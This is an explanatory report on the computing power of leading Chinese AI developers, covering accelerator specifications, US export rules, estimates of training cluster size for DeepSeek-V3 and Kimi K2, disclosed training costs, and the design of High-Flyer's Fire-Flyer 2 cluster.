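# The computing power behind DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and other leading Chinese AI developers

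## The developers, the chips and the question to be settled

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which takes so much arithmetic that it requires accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Examples include the graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia and the Ascend series of the Chinese company Huawei. A cluster is a group of accelerators on a network fast enough for all of them to work together on one training run. A developer's fleet is all the accelerators it can use, whether owned or rented, in one place or many. News reports seldom distinguish between the two, but a developer with a fleet of 50,000 chips may not have a cluster of that size.

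The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022 to limit what Chinese developers can train. It is disputed how much computing power those developers have, and few of them publish figures.

### The developers

Eight companies matter most here.

- DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI in its trading and spun the company off in May 2023. According to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, the two often share chips, and DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres.
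- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models.
- Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax makes models for text, speech and video, and consumer apps on top of them.
- Meituan is a food-delivery and local-services company with a model family of its own, LongCat.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao models.
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.

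Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also sell cloud computing, so they use their chips to serve paying customers and run their own apps as well as to train models. Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong and therefore publish accounts.

### Training and inference

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by training on trillions of them. Post-training then adjusts the model through fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and is rewarded for the better ones. Inference is running the finished model to answer users.

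In each step of pre-training, the chips process different portions of a batch of text, calculate how every parameter should change, combine their results over the network and update the model. No chip can start the next step until the update is complete. The model is also far too big for a single chip. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at two bytes each take up 3.2 terabytes. That would fill the entire memory of 40 Nvidia H800s, before counting the intermediate results that training has to keep. LongCat 2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". This reduces the arithmetic but adds network traffic, because the experts sit on different machines. Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that one slow or failed machine can delay thousands of others. So with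 ordinary methods, fifty groups of 1,000 chips in fifty cities are not equivalent to one cluster of 50,000 for pre-training.

Inference requires much less coordination between chips. Each copy of a large model needs some tens of chips close together, but the copies don't exchange data, so a developer can run them in different cities and on different makes of chip. Much of post-training can be split up the same way. Cunningham notes that modern reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating answers, which independent copies can do, while fine-tuning and parameter updates still need the whole group of chips to work in sync. So a report that a company "trained" a model on a certain chip may be true of only some stages of training.

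Cunningham suggests that the final pre-training run may use a fifth or less of all the computing that goes into a model, with the rest going to experiments, smaller trial models and post-training. A developer therefore needs priority access to a large cluster for many months, even if the final run takes only weeks.

### The chips

The table lists the accelerators named most often in claims about Chinese developers. The H100, H800, H20 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, the A100 to the previous generation and the B300 to the later Blackwell generation. Speed is given in trillions of arithmetic operations per second (TFLOPS) on 16-bit numbers. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its own memory, and it often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does.

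| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 1 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 1 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 1 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 288 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 400 | 64 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
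| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.81 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (top version) | 547 | 144 | 4.0 | 0.55 |

The figures in the Nvidia rows come from the company's data sheets. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) lists most of them together. Nvidia's headline speeds are often twice those in the table because Nvidia assumes that the chip can skip half of the operations. The GB300, which pairs the B300 with Nvidia's own central processor, is slightly faster, at about 2,500 TFLOPS.

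The last column divides each chip's 16-bit speed by the H100's. For the H20 this is 148 / 989 = 0.15, so 100,000 H20s count as 15,000 H100s. The conversion can change a comparison considerably. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts legal deliveries of Nvidia GPUs to China in 2024 at roughly one million and Huawei's output of the 910B that year at 200,000, a ratio of five to one. If the Nvidia chips were all H20s, they would equal 150,000 H100s against about 80,000 for Huawei's, a ratio of less than two to one.

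Huawei's rows are less certain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the 910B 80 TFLOPS above the original Ascend 910's 320, for a total of 400. Sources conflict on the 910C. CSET believes that Huawei meant it to double the 910B's performance but cut its specifications back to the 910B's level, possibly because of manufacturing trouble. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists it at up to 800 TFLOPS. Huawei's own numbers are closer to the higher figure. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech to a company conference, Xu (2025) said a system of 384 such chips delivers up to 300,000 TFLOPS, or about 781 each.

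The 950DT comes in several versions. The top one has 547 TFLOPS at 16 bits, according to Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on the Ascend line and takes the figure from Huawei's white paper. Huawei also advertises a server with eight 950DTs that has 3,400 TFLOPS and 768 GB in total, so each of its chips has 425 TFLOPS at 16 bits and 96 GB, and counts as 0.43 of an H100. Even the top version is slower than the 910C at 16 bits, but the 950DT can handle 8-bit floating-point numbers directly, at 1,034 TFLOPS, which the 910C cannot. DeepSeek trains in that format. Xu said the 950DT was planned for the fourth quarter of 2026, so it could have played little part in models released before then.

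H100-equivalents make it possible to add up different kinds of chips, but they measure only rated arithmetic speed. The H800 counts as 1 even though Nvidia slowed its connection to other chips, which matters in a large training run. The H20 counts as 0.15, yet it has more memory and more memory bandwidth than the H100. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) expected one of Nvidia's new chips for China to outperform the H100 by over 20% at running language models. A fleet of H20s can therefore have a lot of capacity for inference but little for pre-training.

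Methods of converting chips into H100 equivalents also differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses "total processing performance", the measure in the US export rules, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number. The B300 reaches 13,500 TFLOPS on 4-bit numbers, so it scores 54,000, against about 15,800 for the H100. By this measure a B300 is worth 3.4 H100s, whereas comparing 16-bit speeds gives 2.3. Two totals for Blackwell chips such as the B300 are therefore comparable only if they use the same conversion method.

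On paper, a B300 has about four times the 16-bit speed of a 950DT. In Cunningham's model, which allows for communication delays, failures and recovery time, a GB300 delivers eight to ten times the speed of a 950DT or 910C in large training runs, but only about three times that of a 950DT in inference. These are estimates, not measurements, but it is plausible that Huawei's disadvantage grows when chips have to work together more closely.

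### Which chips the United States has let China buy

The dates below show when a Chinese company could lawfully have bought a given chip from Nvidia, which helps in judging claims about purchases.

- October 2022: the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, restricted chips that combined high speed with a fast link to other chips. That covered the A100 and H100. Nvidia replaced them in China with the A800 and H800, which had slower links.
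- October 2023: the bureau dropped the link-speed test and tightened the limits on arithmetic, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. By November Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.
- April 2025: the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, which halted sales. It began to grant licences that August, by which time Chinese officials were discouraging purchases.
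- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government.
- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on total processing performance and have less than 6.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The H200 and H20 pass both tests. The B300 fails both.
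- August 2026: the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences, as reported by James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most of each company's US-approved allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.
- November 2026: Nvidia stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre products to China, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) records. Two days later a US rule on remote access to chips in data centres abroad took effect.

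Kress's statement covers the H20 as well as the H200, since both are Hopper chips that need a licence. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. US law still allows case-by-case approval, so in late 2026 the Chinese government is at least part of the obstacle. Reuters reported in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had each received about 10,000.

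Kress spoke on the record for a listed company, while the stockpile figure of 600,000 H200s comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kress put licensed Hopper sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would buy 96,000 H200s at $25,000 each, the price for early 2023 in the data behind Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. At the same price, 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Earlier quarters may account for the difference, but the stockpile figure needs better support before anyone relies on it.

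The dates also don't show which chips are in China. The same Reuters report describes buyers turning to intermediaries and gives mainland asking prices of more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips.

### The state network and the question

China also has a state programme, the national computing network, to build data centres across the country, link them with fast lines and schedule work among them, so that users in the crowded east can draw on cheaper land and power in the west. It is organised around eight regional hubs, which the government had approved by February 2022: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao Greater Bay Area, Chengdu–Chongqing, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Companies also build in these regions on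 their own account, so a data centre's location in a hub does not prove that the state directs what runs there. Huawei, for example, has a data centre full of Ascend chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates its AI computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the American site that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest.

The question is whether the pre-training of China's most capable models depends on a few clusters controlled by private companies, and whether those clusters lie outside the national computing network. Either could be true without the other, since a handful of private clusters could all be inside the network's hubs, or a large number could be outside them. The first part requires evidence of each cluster's size and who controls it, and the second requires evidence of its location and the terms on which it accepts jobs. If both are true, an observer will learn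 little about frontier training from official statistics on the network's capacity, and more from the purchases and leases of perhaps a dozen companies.

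## Estimating the smallest cluster that could have trained a model

Some Chinese developers publish the size of a model and the amount of text they trained it on, but not how many chips they used. An outsider can use those two figures to estimate how much arithmetic the pre-training took. They can then estimate the minimum size of the cluster by assuming how long the run lasted and how efficiently the chips worked.

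### The formula

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of non-integer numbers. For pre-training, the usual approximation is:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a mixture-of-experts model uses for a given token. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the chip multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

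The time this takes on a given cluster is:

days = training compute / (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

Peak speed is measured in operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. It stays well below 100% because chips sit idle while they wait for data from their own memory and from other chips. In the Epoch AI analysis *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s.

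Swapping "days" and "chips" in the second formula gives an estimate of the cluster's size. The estimate depends on the deadline, since half as many chips can do the same work in twice the time, as long as the model still fits in their memory.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published every number that the formulas need in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with a cluster of 2,048 H800s. So:

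6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek said pre-training took 2.664 million H800-hours, where one H800-hour is one chip running for one hour. Spread over 2,048 chips, that is 1,301 hours, or 54 days. At the H800's peak 16-bit speed of 989 TFLOPS, the chips could have done at most 2.664 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The run needed 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so utilisation was about 35%.

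V3 did much of its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which an H800 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Utilisation was about 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak, half the figure for the same run measured against the 16-bit peak. A utilisation figure therefore means little without the number format.

The result makes the disclosure believable. At 35%, DeepSeek was at the top of Denain and Wu's range, which suggests good but not extraordinary engineering. To do the same job in 54 days on 500 chips, the company would have needed 142% of their 16-bit peak, which is impossible, or 71% of their 8-bit peak, which is about four times the 8-bit utilization implied by DeepSeek's report.

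DeepSeek's engineers later published timings that fit this estimate. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured 272.8 billion tokens a day when training V3 on 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days. They put utilisation at 39% of the 16-bit peak, which is higher than the formula would give because they counted 250 billion operations per token instead of 222 billion. The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. They also give a figure of 44%, which counts attention between all pairs of tokens, including pairs that the model ignores.

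The same measurements partly explain why the chips ran below their full speed. Chips sat idle for about 2 seconds of each 19.9-second training step while other parts of the cluster finished. Up to 20 of the processing units on each H800 were also busy moving data between chips.

This agreement is reassuring, but both documents come from DeepSeek. The total of 2.664 million hours is also exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours DeepSeek gives for each trillion tokens, so the company may have multiplied a typical rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up logged hours. In that case, the total could omit stoppages. Outsiders can count the parameters because DeepSeek released the model, but they have to rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens. If the model had been trained on 30 trillion tokens, the same cluster would have needed 110 days.

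The arithmetic also cannot rule out a larger cluster. If DeepSeek had used 10,000 H800s for 54 days, utilisation would have been 7%, which is wasteful but possible. The calculation shows that 2,048 chips were enough, but the evidence that DeepSeek used no more is its own account.

### Kimi K2

Moonshot disclosed less about Kimi K2, a model it released in 2025. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's technical report, the model has about 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens with H800s. The report's description of the cluster gives no number of chips. The training compute is:

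6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion = 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a tenth less than V3. The table shows how many H800s would finish the training in 30, 60 or 90 days, at the low end, middle and high end of Denain and Wu's range.

| Utilisation | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3,300 | 1,700 | 1,100 |
| 25% | 4,600 | 2,300 | 1,500 |
| 15% | 7,700 | 3,900 | 2,600 |

The plausible range is therefore about 1,100 to 7,700 chips. A middle guess, a 60-day run at 25%, gives 2,300. DeepSeek reached 35% with the help of 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer that trains in 16 bits may well do worse.

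Moonshot designed its training software to run on any multiple of 32 nodes (servers with eight GPUs each), so the smallest cluster it could use was 256 GPUs. At 35% utilisation, 256 H800s would have taken 389 days to train K2, which is technically feasible but far too slow for a company competing to release models. Moonshot said it wanted this flexibility because the amount of hardware available often changes during training. The size of K2's cluster may therefore have changed during training, in which case any single figure would be an average.

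### The $5.576 million figure

The best-known number about DeepSeek comes from the same H800-hours. The company multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of training V3 | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

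DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it probably never paid such a bill. At the prices Denain and Wu consider, $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the same hours would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

The total covers only the runs that produced V3 and, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, excludes earlier research and tests of architectures, algorithms and data. The 5,000 hours of post-training look small partly because V3 learned to reason from the output of a DeepSeek model from the R1 series, whose own training is not counted in the table.

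Press accounts often dropped these conditions. The News' *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* described the sum as money that DeepSeek claimed to have "spent" on chips, and as a partial cause of a sell-off by investors. But $5.576 million would not have bought the cluster, or even its cables and switches. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network for 2,048 chips costs about $9 million.

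### R1 and the chips that serve users

R1 is the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. People often confuse its cost with V3's, as Epoch AI complained in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3's pre-trained model.

DeepSeek disclosed the cost of that second part only when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. It was $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The updated *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, and the same number for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating examples for fine-tuning took another 5,000 H800-hours. The total is 147,000 H800-hours,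 about 5% of what V3 took, again priced at $2 each. The total excludes the A100 hours DeepSeek spent first trying the method on a 30-billion-parameter model.

In early 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of running inference for V3 and R1 at $87,072 a day, assuming the same $2 per H800-hour, The News reported. Dividing that by $2 and by 24 hours gives an average of 1,814 H800s, or about 227 eight-GPU nodes.

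Together, DeepSeek's disclosures imply a minimum of only about 2,000 H800s. The company used 2,048 chips to train V3, 512 to train R1 and 1,814 to serve users, but it had finished training V3 by the end of 2024, so the same chips could have done all three jobs at different times.

### How the method goes wrong

Compute is proportional to the number of training tokens, so when a developer keeps that number secret, the estimate depends on a guess. Denain and Wu faced a similar gap with Hailuo 02, a video model from MiniMax, and their 90% confidence interval for its training cost was $5 million to $51 million. A tenfold uncertainty in compute makes the size of the cluster equally uncertain. Not knowing the type of chip can add almost as much uncertainty. At the same utilisation, it would take about 11,000 H20s to match the 1,700 H800s in the table for Kimi K2.

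Producing synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote, takes computation that the formula doesn't count. Moonshot, for example, had a language model rephrase some of K2's training text and then checked the new versions against the originals.

- Reading the original ten times gave 23.8% accuracy.
- Reading a single rephrased version ten times gave 27.4%.
- Reading ten different rephrasings once each gave 28.9%.

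All three have about the same training compute under the formula, but the last needed ten times as much rewriting as the second. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training on it takes. So if a model of K2's size had written a fifth of K2's training tokens (Moonshot doesn't give the overall share), the writing would have added about 7% to the compute. The increase in chip-hours would have been larger, because chips generally do less useful arithmetic per hour in inference than in training. But other chips could do this work in advance, so it adds to the total number of chips a developer needs without changing the minimum size of the training cluster.

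The formula works least well for reinforcement learning, because outsiders rarely know how many answers the model generated or how long they were. R1-Zero is an exception. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or 5.3 million in total, and capped answers at 32,768 tokens for most of the run and 65,536 for the rest. Even if every answer had reached the cap, the model would have generated 211 billion tokens, 1.4% of V3's pre-training total. But R1-Zero's training took 101,000 H800-hours, 3.8% of V3's pre-training time. Each token therefore took at least two and a half times as many chip-hours as in pre-training, and probably far more, since many answers must have been much shorter than the cap.

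Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating answers a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu allow for this by assuming lower utilisation, though their main text gives a range of 5% to 20% and their appendix 1% to 10%. An estimate of pre-training compute alone leaves out more of the total as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

The estimates also leave out compute used in failed runs. A developer that abandoned a run halfway and started again would have used 50% more compute, but the published model would look the same. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return V3 to an earlier saved version, and Moonshot reported no sudden jumps in K2's error during training. If both accounts are right, the estimates for these two models leave out little.

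Experiments are a larger omission. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek tests each new technique extensively on small models, tunes it a little at large scale and then puts everything into one full run. Some of the test models are fairly large. DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. Moonshot trained a 53-billion-parameter model, on which an early version of its training method proved unstable, and a series of smaller models to decide how many experts K2 should have.

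Such experiments can reduce the compute needed for the final run. Moonshot found that a design with one expert in eight active needed 1.69 times as much compute as K2's one in 48 to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. A small final run may therefore result from a lot of earlier research, so it is weak evidence that the developer has little computing power.

### The final run's share of research compute

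The best recent figures come from Denain and Wu, who published them in March 2026. MiniMax and Zhipu had to disclose their spending on research computing when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models each company released. They shifted the dates by three months because developers pay for computing before a model comes out. They also compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

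| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

"Final runs" here includes post-training. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, models that the companies never released and other research.

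These shares are rough. Denain and Wu took most of their figures for final runs from Epoch AI's database of training compute, so the estimates have the problems described above. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02. Without MiniMax's video models, it falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%, though 12% is probably too low because the research spending still includes work on video. Zhipu's spending figure covers only computing services bought from other companies, not its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. The percentages are also shares of spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than in a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation.

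Denain and Wu consider whether companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by copying what works elsewhere, which would raise the final run's share. MiniMax fits that idea, but Zhipu doesn't. They draw no firm conclusion because they have only three companies and wide margins of error.

No comparable figure exists for DeepSeek, but if V3's 2.788 million H800-hours were the same 9.6% to 22.6% of the research computing behind it, the total would be 12 million to 29 million hours. Between 1,400 and 3,300 H800s running nonstop could supply that in a year. Even with a generous allowance for research, the estimate is a few thousand chips, whereas Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek and High-Flyer have access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs.

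The two numbers don't contradict each other. The calculation from V3 gives a floor for one cluster, or at most for the research behind one model, and it holds only if DeepSeek didn't overstate the number of training tokens. It excludes chips that were serving users, training other models or running High-Flyer's trades. Estimating the whole fleet requires other evidence, such as purchase records, company accounts or what a developer has published about its machines.

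## Reading a cluster from its builder's papers: Fire-Flyer

Engineers at DeepSeek have described two of the company's clusters in detail. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) covers Fire-Flyer 2, the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought before DeepSeek existed. Zhao and colleagues cover the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3.

### How High-Flyer came to own 10,000 A100s

High-Flyer dates its first trade based on deep learning to 21 October 2016, and by the end of 2017 it was using AI in almost all its strategies. Its models then became too large to train on a single machine. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, the journalist 于 (2023) quotes the founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the firm had 100 GPUs in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and later 10,000. It kept the first few hundred GPUs in a commercial data centre, then built its own server room.

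The first cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, had 500 GPUs at the start and 1,100 "accelerator cards" when it went into use in 2020. It cost about 200 million yuan ($28 million). Baptista reported for Reuters in early 2025 that the cards were A100s. But High-Flyer doesn't name the model, and 于 described the firm as one of the first in the Asia-Pacific region to get an A100, in 2021. If that date is right, a cluster running in 2020 must have started with other cards. High-Flyer retired Fire-Flyer 1 after 18 months, and Liang said the firm had sold old cards second-hand, so the 1,100 should not be added to later totals.

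Fire-Flyer 2 followed in 2021 and cost 1 billion yuan ($138 million). 于 and Baptista both say it had about 10,000 A100s. By one Chinese magazine's count, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs in 2023.

The 10,000 GPUs probably did not all arrive in 2021. High-Flyer reports that it doubled the cluster's capacity in 2022, and that jobs used 56.74 million GPU-hours that year at an average occupancy of at least 96%. At 96% occupancy, 10,000 GPUs would have run for 84 million GPU-hours over the year, and 5,000 for 42 million. The reported figure fits a cluster that grew from 5,000 to 10,000 GPUs about two-thirds of the way through 2022. Baptista's statement that the cluster was running long before the US restrictions of autumn 2022 therefore seems right for the first half of the chips but less certain for the second. It is also unclear whether the 1 billion yuan paid for both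 halves.

Liang told 于 that purely quantitative investing would need only a few cards and that curiosity was the main reason for buying more, but High-Flyer advertises Fire-Flyer 2 as a platform for its quantitative researchers. The firm also shared the cluster, and 27% of the GPU-hours in 2022 were idle capacity that it gave to research. Outsiders could apply for an account and run jobs remotely, according to High-Flyer's *开始使用 hfai* (2022), a guide to its training software.

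### How Fire-Flyer 2 works

The designers expected to train models with fewer than a billion parameters, which need little memory and produce modest traffic between chips. They therefore bought A100s as PCIe cards instead of buying Nvidia's own server, the DGX-A100. The cards plug into the standard slots of an ordinary server and exchange data through those slots, while the DGX-A100 joins all eight of its GPUs with a fast connection called NVLink. Each card has 40 GB of memory, half as much as the larger version of the A100.

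A node holds eight GPUs, two 32-core AMD processors and one network card that carries 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second. The DGX-A100 has nine such network cards. When High-Flyer turned to large language models, the engineers added NVLink bridges, which connect the GPUs in pairs at 600 gigabytes a second.

Fire-Flyer 2's nodes connect to "leaf" switches, and "spine" switches connect the leaves to each other, an arrangement called a two-layer fat tree. Each switch has 40 ports. A leaf uses 20 for nodes and 20 for spines, so 40 leaves and 20 spines can serve 800 nodes at full speed. The cluster has about 1,250 GPU nodes and nearly 200 storage servers, too many for one tree. To avoid paying for a third layer of switches, the engineers built two trees, or zones, with about 600 GPU nodes each. Every storage server has two network cards, one for each zone.

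Only a few links join the two zones. The scheduler lets at most one job at a time span both, and only one pair of nodes in that job communicates between them. In practice, Fire-Flyer 2 is closer to two clusters of 5,000 GPUs than to one of 10,000. An and colleagues say a job could run efficiently across all the nodes at once, but their largest communication test used 1,440 GPUs and their largest training test used 640.

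**HFReduce.** At the end of each training step, the GPUs have to add together their gradients, the changes that each has calculated for the parameters. Nvidia's software for this, NCCL, passes the gradients around a ring of GPUs, which on these servers uses almost twice as much PCIe capacity as sending them in and out once. High-Flyer's replacement, HFReduce, does the addition on the CPU:

1. Each GPU copies its gradients, a chunk at a time, into the server's main memory.
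2. The CPU adds up the eight sets.
3. The servers exchange their sums over the network along two branching trees, adding as they go, until every server has the total.
4. The CPU sends the total back to the GPUs.

HFReduce doesn't use the GPUs' arithmetic units, so they can keep calculating while it runs. With 186 MiB of data and 16 to 1,440 GPUs, it moved 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s between servers, against 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s for NCCL. The theoretical limit is 13.3 GB/s, because HFReduce reads or writes each byte 24 times and main memory handles about 320 GB/s. It fell short of that limit mainly because two of the eight GPUs share one port on the processor. Adding gradients in pairs over the NVLink bridges beforehand raised the speed above 10 GB/s. NCCL was slower partly because these AMD processors are slow at direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so the comparison applies only to this kind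 of server.

**HaiScale** is the training library built on HFReduce. It starts combining the gradients of a model's last layers while the GPUs are still working on the earlier ones, and it can split a large model across many GPUs. It trained VGG16, an image model, in half the time that PyTorch, the standard library, took with NCCL.

Tests with language models are more relevant here. Going from 64 to 512 GPUs cut each training step for LLaMA-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model, from 64.1 to 9.7 seconds. An and colleagues call this 91% efficiency, but eight times the GPUs gave only 6.6 times the speed, which is 82%. If each step processed 4,096 sequences of 2,048 tokens, as the stated settings suggest, the 512 GPUs reached about 42% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is good for servers with one network card each.

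DeepSeek's own 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model scaled less well. Relative to 40 GPUs, its efficiency was 93% on 320 GPUs and 76% on 640. Because efficiency fell this much on a small fraction of the cluster, there is reason to doubt that all 10,000 GPUs could have trained one such model efficiently.

Fire-Flyer stores training data and saved copies of models on 180 storage servers with 16 solid-state drives each. Its 3FS file system spreads every file over many drives and keeps duplicates. To prevent network congestion, a storage server sends data only after the receiving machine approves the transfer, and that machine limits how many servers can send at once. The engineers measured a read speed of 8 TB/s out of a possible 9.

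The HAI Platform, the cluster's scheduler, assigns whole nodes to jobs and can interrupt them. An interrupted job saves its state, gives up its nodes and later continues from the same point. An and colleagues credit this system with 99% utilisation, meaning the share of time that nodes have work rather than the share of their peak speed used for model arithmetic.

**Failures.** The cluster recorded 12,970 GPU errors in one year. NVLink bridges accounted for 43%, and 55% were in categories that usually indicate software problems. In a separate count, there were 292 memory, network and serious GPU faults between October 2023 and March 2024, or 1.6 a day, including 89 network faults. Jobs save their state every five minutes, so they lose little work when they fail, and a weekly test identifies faulty nodes for removal. The GPUs' built-in checks missed some errors, which showed up only when a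 model's training went wrong.

These records are some of the paper's best evidence. They show that a large A100 cluster was still running in March 2024, about three years after High-Flyer began building it.

### Performance, cost and power against Nvidia's server

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX-A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured 16-bit speed per GPU (TFLOPS) | 220 | 263 |
| Measured speed per GPU in TF32, a higher-precision format (TFLOPS) | 107 | 131 |
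| Relative price of a server | 60 | 100 |
| Average power per server (watts) | 2,500 | 4,200 |
| Switches for about 10,000 GPUs | 122 | 1,320 |
| Relative price of the whole cluster | 50 | 100 |

From these figures, An and colleagues conclude that their cluster delivers about 80% of a DGX system's performance for half the cost and with 40% less energy. The speeds come from multiplying large matrices, which tests the GPUs but hardly tests the connections between them. The power figures come from training ResNet, an image model. An and colleagues don't report training the same language model on both kinds of cluster, where a DGX system's extra links would help most. Part of the cost saving came from buying much less network equipment.

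The power figures support the stated size. At 2,500 watts each, 1,250 servers draw 3.1 megawatts, and An and colleagues put the whole installation at just over 3 megawatts. The number of nodes, the layout of the switches and the storage speed are also consistent with each other. All these figures come from the builder, but inventing a cluster in this much detail without contradictions would be hard, and High-Flyer had little reason to try, since it could buy A100s lawfully when it began building.

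### The H800 cluster behind V3

Fire-Flyer 2 is larger than the cluster that trained V3 when measured by rated 16-bit speed. Its 10,000 A100s equal about 3,200 H100s, while the V3 cluster's H800s equal 2,048. But H800s can do the 8-bit arithmetic that V3 used, which A100s cannot, and the H800 servers have far better network connections.

The H800's NVLink runs at 400 GB/s, against 900 GB/s on the H100. DeepSeek's servers made up for some of this with eight 400-gigabit network cards, one for each GPU, plus another for storage. Each GPU therefore had 16 times the network capacity of one in Fire-Flyer 2, where eight GPUs share a 200-gigabit card.

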